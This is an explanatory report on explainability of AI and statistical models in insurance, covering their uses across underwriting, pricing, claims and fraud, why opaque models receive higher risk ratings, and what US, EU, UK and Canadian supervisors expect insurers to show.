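# Explainability in insurance AI: why opaque models are rated riskier, what audits require, and what post-hoc explanations can show

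## What do insurers use AI to decide, and what does it mean to explain a decision?

Insurers use statistical models and artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to insure, what to charge, which claims to pay and which to investigate. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output. Some of these models are one-line formulas, while others contain billions of numbers, and nobody can trace by hand how those turn an application form into an answer. Supervisors, who check that insurers treat customers lawfully and stay solvent, expect insurers to account for both kinds. For the complex models, insurers often use a second method to explain the output after the model has run, and that explanation can differ from what the model did.

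### From quote to claim

Insurers can use a model at almost every point in their dealings with a customer. Some of the best detail comes from US state regulators, who work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Ten states surveyed home insurers in 2022 and 2023, and Gaffney (2023) summarised the 194 replies in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*.

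A customer first gets a quote by answering some questions about the house or car. The insurer adds data from other sources, and software calculates a provisional price. For homes, the added data can include the state of the roof, the location and a consumer score. Customers may know little about this added data. When the regulators asked insurers whether they tell customers more about it than the law requires, almost all said no.

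The next step is underwriting, where insurers decide whether to accept the applicant and on what terms. Ninety-one of the home insurers used AI for underwriting, mostly to refuse applications automatically, to inform a person's decision to refuse, or to verify facts about the property. About half of the underwriting models were used for automation. Life insurers also use models to approve or deny applications and to place people in risk classes.

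If the insurer accepts the risk, it sets the premium, a step actuaries call rating. It starts with the expected cost of claims, which is the number of claims a similar customer is expected to make in a year multiplied by the average cost of such a claim. It then adds expenses and profit. Sixty-eight home insurers reported using AI in rating, largely to sort customers into rating classes or to predict who will stay at renewal. Most home insurance rating still used older techniques, and the regulators' experts suspected that the regulators' own transparency requirements were one reason.

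When a customer makes a claim, a model may route it to the right handler, estimate damage from photographs, or flag possible subrogation (recovering the money from whoever caused the loss). In parallel surveys, 50 car insurers but only two home insurers used AI to set the settlement amount. Health insurers also decide some cases before treatment, through prior authorization. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), 52 companies selling individual health plans reported a role for AI in approving these requests, and 9 reported a role in denying them.

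Models check claims for suspicious patterns and refer some to fraud investigators. A referral can delay payment, though it does not mean the claim is refused, and the customer may never learn that a model prompted it. Most of the home insurers' referral models augmented a human decision, meaning that the model suggested an answer and a person decided.

### How many insurers use it

NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page updated in April 2026, lists the share of US insurers that use AI or plan to use or explore it: 88% in car insurance, 70% in home, 58% in life and 92% in health. These figures are hard to compare because, as Humphreys pointed out, the health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, the industry's traditional pricing formulas, as AI, and the car and home surveys did not. Because the figures include plans, they are also higher than current use, which NAIC puts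 at 84% among health insurers.

The *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), by the European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, covers 209 insurers as of 2022. Half of the respondents used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance. The table lists the report's counts by decision beside Gaffney's shares for US home insurers.

| Decision | US home insurers using AI, 2022–23 (share of 194) | European insurers using AI, 2022 (number) |
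|---|---|---|
| Underwriting | 47% | 62 |
| Pricing | 35% | 71 |
| Claims | 54% | 78 |
| Fraud detection | 42% | 82 |

Some European respondents may have counted uses they only expected, so the right-hand column is probably a little high for its date. The column is also old and includes little generative AI, which produces text or images. When EIOPA (2026) asked 347 insurers about generative AI, nearly two-thirds already used it, though mostly in trials. Sixty-four percent of the uses were back-office tasks, such as extracting data from medical reports or drafting letters. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, made up 84 of 957 uses, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

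Supervisors worldwide gave a similar account in the *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2025) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). They saw generative AI most often in claims handling, chatbots and fraud detection, and less often in pricing and underwriting. Several could not say what their insurers used AI for. California's insurance department was still asking its insurers this in November 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

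### Four kinds of model

The generalized linear model (GLM) is the standard against which regulators and actuaries judge everything else. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, give a small one for the average cost of a car claim:

log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁ × driver's age + β₂ × vehicle's age + β₃ × male

The last term applies only if the driver is a man. The βs are coefficients, numbers that the insurer estimates from past claims. Because the left side is a logarithm, each coefficient translates into a multiplier on the expected cost. If β₂ were −0.03, one more year of vehicle age would multiply the expected cost by e^−0.03, or about 0.97, whoever was driving. A reader can see the direction and size of every factor's effect and can redo the calculation on a calculator.

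That ease depends on the formula staying short. Kuo and Lupton then add a squared term for vehicle age and let the driver's age interact with both vehicle age and sex. One more year of driver's age now changes the logarithm of the cost by β₁, plus another coefficient times the vehicle's age, plus a third coefficient if the driver is a man. The model is still a GLM, but no single coefficient gives the effect of the driver's age.

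Gradient-boosted trees combine many decision trees, each a chain of if-then questions (is the driver under 25? is the car over ten years old?) that ends in a prediction. Boosting fits one small tree, fits a second to the first one's errors, then a third to the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds, and adds up their predictions. Anyone can follow a single tree, but the price comes from the sum of all of them, and the same factor may appear in many trees with different effects depending on the other answers.

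A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. One can write down the whole equation, and in most cases the same inputs always give the same prediction, so Kuo and Lupton are right to call it a misconception that nobody knows how such a model computes its output. But a reader cannot tell from a weight in the middle of the equation what it has to do with driving.

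Large language models are large neural networks that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and the software draws one at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, write that developers often disclose little about the training data. Even when a developer publishes the weights, outsiders struggle to predict what the model will do.

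According to EIOPA's 2024 report, insurers mostly used regressions and tree-based models and expected to move gradually towards neural networks. The mix varies by task. About a third of US home insurers' claims models were already neural networks, which work well on photographs and speech.

### Explainability and interpretability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, two terms that many writers use interchangeably. They define explainability as the extent to which a person can be given an explanation of a model's output, such as why it recommended accepting an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, such as the steps by which it arrived at a recommendation not to insure a house. On these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable.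 Both are matters of degree, so a supervisor may well find that a model has either property "to a certain extent".

Other bodies define these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses them, using explainability for how a system reached a decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. US banking regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. Kuo and Lupton would have actuaries, regulators and the public agree on a list of questions, and would call a model interpretable if its explanations answered them. An insurer's promise of "explainable" AI therefore means rather little unless the insurer says which definition it is using. The definitions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use are helpful for auditing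 because they separate two kinds of evidence an insurer might offer, an account of the output and access to the mechanism.

One way to explain a decision is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short GLM or a small decision tree, and read the explanation off the model itself. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that make this possible. The model may have few active parameters, or a person may be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Failing that, a person may be able to understand one part of the model without the rest. The paper illustrates this last property with a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so a doctor who reduced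 treatment based on the prediction would have put them in danger. Someone who can inspect the asthma term separately has a chance of catching the mistake.

The other route is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method analyzes what the model did after it has run. The best-known methods are SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs; LIME, which fits a simple model around one case; and counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have altered the result. A small GLM is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it also needs to be checked for faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually determined the output.

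Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as one driver's premium, while a global explanation describes the model's overall behavior. Permutation importance, which Delcaillau and colleagues describe, is a simple global method. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of past policies, shuffles the drivers' ages among those policies while leaving everything else unchanged, and measures the error again. The more the error grows, the more the model relies on age. However, shuffling creates people who could not exist (Delcaillau and colleagues mention a man two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms), and when two inputs carry much the same information, each can look less important than it is. Even a flawless ranking of the inputs would not explain any one person's premium. Kuo and Lupton note that a policyholder usually wants something narrower still,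 such as why a coworker with a similar car pays less.

### Why a reader may be unable to see inside

A model is opaque when the person who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. Complexity gets most of the attention as a cause, rightly so for neural networks and large sets of trees, but secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Suppose a vendor sells insurers a roof-risk score that is a weighted sum of five measurements. An actuary could understand the formula in a minute, but if the vendor treats the weights as a trade secret, the insurer and its supervisor see only the score.

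Third parties developed 42% of the 2,413 models that home insurers listed for Gaffney's survey, and the insurers named 95 different suppliers. Among UK financial firms of all kinds, third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the business, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). IAIS reports that AI providers do not commonly give a full overview of their training and modelling techniques, citing intellectual property.

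A model's opacity can also depend on who reviews it. Kuo and Lupton cite a 2017 NAIC survey in which regulators most often named complex filings, or a lack of resources or expertise, as a key obstacle to reviewing GLMs and other predictive models. Thirty-three state regulators wanted help with GLMs, which the industry presents as transparent.

These causes call for different remedies. Disclosure under a confidentiality agreement can address secrecy, and training or an outside expert can make up for missing knowledge, but these remedies do little about complexity. Even if a vendor disclosed every weight in a neural network, a skilled examiner would be unable to say why it rejected a particular applicant.

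### Who does the checking

The first reviewers inside the company are model validators, who work independently of the people who built the model and test whether it is sound and fit for its purpose. Internal audit generally has the narrower job of checking that the company follows its own rules for managing models, though some supervisors also want an independent review of the models themselves. Both groups can usually examine the code and data of an in-house model, but they may have no more access to a purchased model than an outsider does.

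Outside the company, US states divide the work. Rate-filing reviewers check an insurer's proposed prices and the reasoning behind them, and may look harder when the increase is large or the model is new. Market conduct examiners review how the insurer treats customers, including in claims and underwriting, while financial examiners review its solvency. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes how twelve states have been piloting a common set of AI questions in both kinds of examination. The November 2026 draft lets examiners leave out GLMs and other fixed formulas on the grounds that rate filings already give enough oversight, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). That is reasonable for a short formula that a reviewer has read, but less convincing for a GLM with dozens of interacting terms, since many regulators said in 2017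 that they needed help with such models.

Courts are the last to examine a model, if they examine it at all. When a policyholder sues over an unpaid claim, or an insurer contests a regulator's order, the judge has to rely on expert witnesses and the documents the parties produce. A validator can run the model on thousands of cases, but a court is more likely to be asked about one, perhaps years later, when the insurer may have replaced the model.

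## Why does limited explainability count as a risk?

Opacity is a risk because models are sometimes wrong, and people who cannot follow a model are slower to notice, prove and repair its mistakes. If a neural network priced every driver correctly, its unreadable weights would not cost anyone money. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gives much the same reason in its *2025 Global Insurance Market Report* (2025), which says that complex models make it hard to interpret decisions, validate outputs and check compliance.

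One can put this as rough arithmetic. The harm a model does in a year is about

number of faults × harm per month from each fault × months until someone finds and fixes it

Opacity mainly lengthens the time it takes to find a model's faults. It can also increase the number of faults that reach customers, because reviewers miss some before launch that they would have caught in a more transparent model.

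Supervisors base this conclusion mostly on reasoning. Neither Pérez-Cruz and colleagues nor EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) cites an insurer that lost money because it could not explain a model, so the insurance examples below are illustrations.

### How opacity leads to harm

Solvency supervisors worry mainly about mispricing. Drawing on the IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that an insurer that cannot explain a complex model may not notice that it is undercharging for some risks, which can eventually hurt its profits and balance sheet.

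Such an error can take years to show up in claims data. Suppose a car insurer's model predicts that 5% of a group of 2,000 drivers will make a claim each year, when the true rate is 5.5%. The insurer expects 100 claims and should get about 110. But the standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of its average, here about 10, so ten extra claims in one year could easily be chance. The gap starts to look suspicious only after four years, when the insurer expects 400 claims and gets about 440, with a standard deviation of 20. Meanwhile, the low price attracts more of the same drivers. With a short GLM, an actuary might have questioned the coefficient before the insurer sold any policies.

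Discrimination can also go unnoticed. An insurer barred from pricing on sex can leave it out of the model and still use a proxy variable, an allowed input that carries information about a protected trait. EIOPA repeats two examples from the European Commission: car insurers may charge more for larger engines, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not price on the driver's height or weight. The Commission allows a proxy if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

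A reviewer who finds body weight in a generalized linear model (GLM) can remove it. In a model made of hundreds of decision trees, occupation, car model and annual mileage might together separate men from women quite well, even though none of them would concern a reviewer on its own. If the insurer knows its customers' sex, it could compare average prices for men and women without examining how the model works. That would reveal a gap, but not how much of it came from engine size and how much from something the insurer could not justify, and the Commission's test depends on that distinction.

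Opacity also weakens model validation, because validators can only challenge the assumptions they can find. US bank supervisors call good validation "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines as critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Suppose a home insurer used to pay only the depreciated value of old roofs. Their owners rarely claimed, so a model fitted to those years predicts that old roofs are cheap to insure. The insurer then begins to pay for full replacement. In a GLM, a validator would see that the predicted cost falls as the roof gets older and ask why, and someone in the claims department would probably remember the old rule. A neural network has no single coefficient for roof age that would prompt the question. Testing the network on other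 claims from the same years would not reveal the problem, since those claims were also made under the old rule.

The validator's job is harder when a vendor built the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the UK financial firms surveyed only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

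Customers can't correct an error if they don't know what it is. Suppose an insurer refuses to renew a home policy because its software scored an aerial photograph of the neighbor's roof by mistake. If the insurer tells the owner that a photograph taken in March showed missing tiles, she can send a picture of her own roof, but if it says only that the property is in poor condition, she has little to offer as proof. EIOPA expects insurers to have a complaints procedure for people harmed by AI and thinks their existing one will normally be enough. That seems optimistic if the person handling the complaint can't see the reason for the score either. The insurer also loses an easy way to find faults in its software when customers can't make specific complaints.

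Finally, an opaque model can make it harder for an insurer to find the cause of a known problem. Suppose referrals to the fraud team double in the week after a vendor updates its model. If the model were a checklist with points for each warning sign, a manager could see that the new version adds points for a large repair chain's redesigned invoice, and remove that item. With an opaque model, staff have to vary the inputs one at a time and compare the results, or wait for the vendor, while honest customers wait for their money. *Machine learning and AI*, by the consultancy Treliant, makes this argument about banks, saying that poor interpretability can make faults difficult and expensive to isolate and fix. This is a consultant's judgment, not a measurement, and the delay presumably varies greatly between faults.

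### Explainability in risk ratings

Companies with many models usually rate each one for risk. The rating determines how often validators test the model, how much its developers must document, and who has to approve it. If explainability affects the rating, an opaque model gets more scrutiny even before anyone has found a fault in it.

In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, presented five factors to US state regulators. According to the minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), they are:

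- how important the decision is, including whether it directly affects a consumer or a financial result;
- how much the system can do on its own;
- whether the company can explain why the system produced a result or took an action;
- how quickly the system can change, through gradual drift or a sudden vendor update;
- how much the insurer depends on a third party, including whether it can test, challenge or override the system itself.

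Imsirovic argued that oversight should strengthen as the stakes, autonomy, opacity, speed of change or dependence increase. These factors fit the arithmetic above fairly well, since high stakes and autonomy raise the harm from each fault, rapid change produces more faults, and opacity and dependence on a vendor delay repairs.

Imsirovic also told the regulators that AI exposures belong in existing risk categories, and that one tool can fall into several of them. Errors in a claims tool begin as an operational problem. They become a regulatory problem if they lead the insurer to treat customers inconsistently, and a financial one if they distort payments or reserves. The presentation was for discussion only and did not change AM Best's rating criteria, so an insurer does not lose its financial rating just because it cannot explain a model.

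Most of the detailed rules on rating models come from bank supervisors. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) asks banks to rate each model on its complexity and its materiality, meaning its size and importance to the business. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) says that banks "may also consider" explainability when assessing complexity, where necessary and particularly with new technologies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put this more strongly, reporting that the PRA names lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex. Seven respondents had complained that the draft was too prescriptive about ratings, and in *PS6/23* (2023) the PRA agreed that the relevant factors would vary between firms and models. Even so, the PRA writes that it would expect higher risk from complex models that are difficult to explain in non-technical terms.

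The PRA's principles explicitly exclude insurers, although an insurer could copy the method. The principles remain in force for banks, and in April 2026 the PRA extended them to the models banks use in stress tests, according to Vivian Lagan in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

US bank supervisors have replaced their rules on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in the handbook *Model Risk Management* (2021) to assess whether a bank's model ratings take explainability into account, an instruction that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. On April 17, 2026, the OCC withdrew the handbook and the 2011 guidance it was based on, in a bulletin also titled *Model Risk Management* (2026).

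In their new joint guidance, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation write that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. They do not list explainability as a factor, and they mention measures of interpretability only as one possible check when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and the agencies will not criticize banks merely for departing from it. The 2021 handbook no longer reflects current US practice.

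Canada's rules matter more for insurance because they cover insurers directly. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on May 1, 2027. OSFI's examples of qualitative factors for rating a model's risk are the model's purpose, its complexity or autonomy, the reliability of its data, its effects on customers and regulatory risk. Explainability is not among these examples but comes up later, when developers decide how much explanation the model's purpose requires and when independent reviewers check whether the model provides it. In a letter about the guideline, OSFI says it added this material after institutions asked for more guidance on explainability.

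An opaque neural network will probably receive a high risk rating in Canada anyway, because it is also complex. But an insurer that looked only at complexity could give a low rating to a simple model with secret weights, such as the vendor's roof score in the previous section, even though nobody at the insurer can check the weights. This problem falls under two items on Imsirovic's list, explanation and dependence on a third party.

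### Source of risk or control

EIOPA writes in its Opinion that AI can create new risks or increase existing ones, in particular because some systems have limited explainability, which can increase the risk of bias. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors and covers insurance AI that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. This includes pricing for car and home insurance, but not for life and health insurance.

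EIOPA then asks insurers to assess the impact a system could have before choosing safeguards in proportion to that impact. The impact criteria in the main text include the scale and sensitivity of the data, the number of customers affected and whether any are vulnerable, how autonomously the system acts, and whether it faces customers or only supports internal work. Insurers should also consider whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion, and how the system could affect their own critical operations, finances, legal obligations and reputation. EIOPA lists explainability among the safeguards, which also include data governance, record keeping and human oversight, rather than among these criteria.

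Limited explainability can be a source of risk and still be left out of the risk assessment, because the impact criteria concern how much damage a system could do, while an explanation helps people prevent or shorten that damage. A car insurance model that sets a million premiums could do the same financial damage whether or not anyone understands how it sets them.

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any controls are applied, from residual risk, which remains after controls such as validation, monitoring and human review. The PRA allows opacity to count towards inherent risk. EIOPA treats an explanation as a control, so a lack of explanation leaves more residual risk unless the insurer compensates in another way.

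Both approaches make sense because they suit different kinds of explainability. A short GLM that a person can read is explainable in itself, which reduces inherent risk. A post-hoc explanation is a control because the insurer has to add and check it. Adding SHAP charts to a large set of trees doesn't make the trees easier to follow, so the insurer should leave the inherent rating unchanged. It should count the charts only against residual risk, and only as far as tests show that the explanations are faithful.

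If the insurer lowered the model's inherent risk rating because it had bought an explanation tool, validators would examine the model less often, even though the tool might be giving them a false picture of it. OSFI's rules would prevent this, because the rating depends on inherent risk and OSFI does not expect residual risk to drive the main oversight of a model. The insurer could still report to senior management that the tool's charts had reduced the residual risk.

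### The models least able to comply

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it "somewhat ironic" that, under these ratings, companies most need to explain the models that are hardest to explain. An opaque model in a high-risk use will probably receive a high rating, and the higher the rating, the more often and more strictly the company must apply its rules for managing models. Many of those rules require someone to understand the model, whether to document its logic, test its assumptions or answer users' questions.

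The result is odd but not a mistake, because a risk-based system is supposed to demand more evidence where errors would do more harm. Excusing a model from scrutiny because it is hard to examine would be stranger. It matters how the insurer responds when it cannot comply. It can choose a simpler model, restrict how it uses the opaque one, or offer other evidence, such as repeated tests of the outputs. It can also produce a tidy explanation that satisfies the checklist but has little to do with how the model works. This last option is the easiest, and a reviewer who only checks whether an explanation exists will encourage it.

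### Can a well-tested opaque model be safer?

One objection is that opacity only hides harm caused by bad data, bad assumptions and careless use. On this view, an opaque model that validators have tested thoroughly may be safer than a readable model that performs badly.

An opaque model could be safer than a readable one if it develops fewer faults. Suppose a readable but weak model develops four faults a year. Each costs customers $50,000 a month and takes staff two months to find and fix, so the annual harm is 4 × $50,000 × 2, or $400,000. A better but opaque model develops one such fault a year, which takes six months to find and fix, so its annual harm is only $300,000. If finding and fixing that fault took more than eight months, the readable model would be safer. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is real, and an insurer that rejected every opaque model on principle would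 sometimes choose the more harmful option.

Some of the supervisors' own material supports the objection. Imsirovic told the NAIC meeting that a company can run more risk with a good predictive model in a badly organized process than with a more sophisticated system under proper control. The US bank agencies accept comparisons with other models and with real outcomes as evidence about a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors who found that AI sometimes gives unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A validator who rejected every surprising result would therefore reject some of these better estimates.

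But the objection assumes a well-tested model, and some outcomes in insurance are hard to test. When an insurer refuses an applicant, it never learns what claims that person would have made, so it cannot easily show that the refusal was a mistake. If a fraud model clears a fraudulent claim and nobody investigates, the insurer may never find out. Liability claims can take years to settle. In the old-roof example, the model would pass a test on past claims because those claims reflect a rule that the insurer has since dropped.

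In cases like these, someone who can read the model might spot an error that the outcomes do not show. Where outcomes arrive quickly and for nearly every case, testing can catch most errors, and opacity should count for much less. The objection therefore holds for only some insurance models, and an insurer has to ask how soon, and for which customers, it would learn that the model was wrong.

### Two opaque models compared

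A hypothetical car insurer uses two opaque models. One, a neural network bought from a vendor, sorts photographs of damaged cars to route each claim to the right team. The other, a large set of boosted trees built by the insurer's own staff, sets the price for 200,000 drivers. The table applies Imsirovic's five factors to both.

| Factor | Photo-sorting tool | Pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | Which team opens the claim first | What 200,000 drivers pay |
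| Autonomy | Sorts photos; a person decides the claim | Sets prices with no person involved |
| Can the insurer explain a result? | Barely | Barely |
| Speed of change | The vendor can update it at any time | Staff refit it once a year |
| Dependence on a third party | High | Low |

The two tools are equally opaque, and the photo tool looks worse on the last two rows, but its errors are easy to catch and do little harm. When it sends a cracked windshield to the team that handles write-offs, the first person to open the file sees the error and passes the file on, and the customer loses perhaps a day. A manager who wants to know how often this happens can look through 500 photographs and count. An insurer would therefore be wrong to give each factor the same number of points and add them up, since that might rate the tools much alike.

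Nobody can check a price like that, because most drivers make no claim in a given year and the expected cost the model predicts can't be observed. The insurer can only compare averages across groups, which can take years, as in the example of the 2,000 drivers. In the meantime, the insurer may be losing money on some customers and overcharging others, who are legally required to buy car insurance in most places.

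EIOPA's approach leads to the same ranking. For systems that process images, where a full explanation is impossible and no suitable alternative exists, EIOPA lets insurers compensate with data governance or human oversight. The person who opens the claim already provides that oversight. The pricing model scores high on several of EIOPA's impact criteria, and a GLM is an obvious alternative, so the insurer has much more to justify.

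The photo tool's low rating depends on how people use it. Imsirovic described how a successful pilot can spread through a company while the process around it stays the same. If busy handlers stopped checking the photographs and accepted the tool's "write-off" label as the decision on the claim, customers would lose their cars when the label was wrong. OSFI wants companies to review a model's rating when its use changes materially, so this tool would need a new rating even if the vendor had not changed the code.

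## What must an insurer be able to show supervisors and auditors?

Supervisors usually expect an insurer to show which models it uses, who is responsible for them, how it tested them and what records it keeps. Many now also ask how the insurer explains a model's outputs, though they rarely name a method or set a standard for the explanation. Much of what they have published is guidance on applying existing laws.

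| Document | What it covers | Legal force for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Bulletin (2023) | AI in any regulated insurance decision | A regulator's expectations under existing law |
| NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (draft, 2026) | The same | Optional questions, which examiners ask under existing powers |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Outside consumer data, and models that use it, in life, car and health insurance | Binding |
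| New York Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Underwriting and pricing | The regulator's reading of existing law |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Binding, with the main duties starting in December 2027 |
| EIOPA Opinion (2025) | Most other insurance AI in the EU | Guidance to national supervisors on existing law |
| IAIS Application Paper (2025) | Insurance AI worldwide | Guidance to supervisors |

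Insurers can't safely ignore a non-binding bulletin. US examiners can demand documents under ordinary insurance law, so an insurer that has disregarded the bulletin may have to explain why.

### The NAIC's Model Bulletin

The NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin in December 2023 as a template that each state's insurance department can issue under its own name. Roughly half the states have done so, according to Mondaq. The Bulletin is based on existing state laws, such as those against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement, and reminds insurers that these laws apply whether a person or a model makes the decision.

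A department that issues the Bulletin expects every insurer to have a written program for its use of AI, which the NAIC calls an AIS Program. The program should make senior managers responsible for AI and cover each system from design to retirement. It should include an inventory of predictive models, documents on how the insurer developed and uses them, and a process for choosing and checking vendors. An examiner may ask for the program, proof that staff follow it, and records of validation and testing.

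Under the NAIC's Bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the risk a system poses to consumers, taking into account how well they can explain its outcomes to the person affected. The Bulletin also lists interpretability among the properties insurers should assess, alongside reproducibility, traceability and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). But it sets no minimum level that a model must reach, and it expressly avoids prescribing particular practices or documents. Two insurers could therefore have equally complete programs even if one knows far more than the other about why its models refuse people.

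### From expectations to examination questions

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement turns these broad expectations into questions for examiners. It is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains. Regulators can choose which parts to use and can change the wording.

The pilot began in March 2026. Some of the twelve states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them to companies as a separate questionnaire. This flexibility made the pilot easier to run, but it may also make answers from different states hard to compare.

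NAIC (2026) published version 5.0 of the Supplement on August 31, with changes based on the pilot. It has four exhibits:

- **Exhibit A** is a count. For each part of the business, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many models directly affect consumers or have a material effect on its finances. It counts GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other models separately. The examiner can also ask for an inventory that gives each model's use and inherent risk.
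- **Exhibit B** concerns the AIS Program, including how the insurer governs AI, tests it and oversees vendors. Examiners can send it as a set of open questions or as a checklist.
- **Exhibit C** asks for details of individual high-risk models, such as their purpose, limitations, testing and effect on consumers.
- **Exhibit D** lists 25 types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, and asks which ones the insurer uses, how its models use them and where they come from.

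Version 5.0 added a question to the open-question form of Exhibit B about how the insurer "ensures explainability and transparency" for AI models that recommend or make decisions. The checklist has no equivalent question, although it has one about how the insurer ensures that vendors' systems are transparent. An examiner who used only the checklist could complete it without asking how the insurer explains the models it built itself.

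Exhibit C has a similar gap. None of its 15 fields covers which explanation method the insurer uses, how staff checked it or when it fails. The closest fields cover the model's limitations and tests of its outputs. An insurer could describe a pricing model made of 800 decision trees, report its accuracy and the date of its last test, and leave out the SHAP charts that its actuaries rely on to understand it. If those charts were misleading, an examiner reading the completed form would have no reason to suspect it.

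The insurer also decides which models count as high-risk, although the examiner can ask how it decided. If the insurer ignores opacity when rating its models, an opaque model may get a low rating and never appear in Exhibit C.

The most useful further questions examiners can ask are often about events. In the August 2026 presentation to state regulators described in the previous section, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. Imsirovic also called a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change "weak evidence". In Imsirovic's experience, companies most often answer questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop, and most of them say this in conversation rather than in writing. If a company's reviewers handled 4,000 referrals last month, an examiner could ask how many of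 the model's results they overturned. If the answer is none, the model may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it produces.

### What changed by version 7.0

The American Council of Life Insurers objected to the scope of the questions. In comments that the NAIC published with version 5.0, it wanted the exhibits to leave out transparent predictive models, such as GLMs and generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up the effects of separate factors, as a simple GLM does, but lets each effect follow a curve. The Council argued that regulators already understand such models and should concentrate on those whose inputs are harder to connect to their outputs. It cited an analysis in which, by its account, EIOPA found that the risks of GLMs and GAMs come mainly from governance and business practices rather than model structure.

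That finding supports asking less demanding questions about how a GLM works, but it is an odd reason to skip questions about how the insurer governs it. An insurer can keep using an outdated territory factor in a simple formula for years if nobody is responsible for updating it. The NAIC warned in version 5.0 that GLMs can lead to unfair discrimination and need effective governance.

By November, insurers had won much of what they asked for, because draft version 7.0 lets regulators exclude GLMs and other fixed formulas. Legal 500 reports that the change followed an industry suggestion that regulators consider whether a model is static and transparent, whatever it is called. That is a better test than the model's name, since a long GLM can be hard to follow. Regulators still decide whether to exclude a model, so an insurer must be ready to justify excluding its own.

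The stated reason is that rate filings already give enough oversight. This does not apply to a fixed formula that sends claims to fraud investigators, because insurers do not file their rules for investigating claims.

The working group also removed a question from Exhibit C on whether the insurer tests for proxy relationships. Industry groups had opposed the question. Examiners can still ask about discrimination under existing law, and version 7.0 still includes a general question about testing. But an insurer can test a model's accuracy without testing whether occupation acts as a proxy for sex, and a general question gives it less reason to disclose that it hasn't tested for proxies.

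Other changes make it harder for insurers to answer the questions with a policy document alone. Version 7.0 includes questions about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, and which changes to a model trigger a new approval or validation. Examiners should also consider whether human reviewers have the authority and experience to overrule the system, and whether records show that they sometimes do. The exhibits also pair questions with requests for supporting documents. However, the working group declined to adopt a formal standard of evidence, and refers examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks for deciding whether to accept an insurer's statement without further evidence.

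The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of November 14 to 17, 2026. Legal 500's article, dated November 18, still describes adoption as a plan.

### Colorado and New York

Colorado has gone beyond guidance with a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms and models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. Such data can include credit information, shopping habits and social media activity. The state's insurance division then adopted Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023 and has covered car and health insurers since October 2025.

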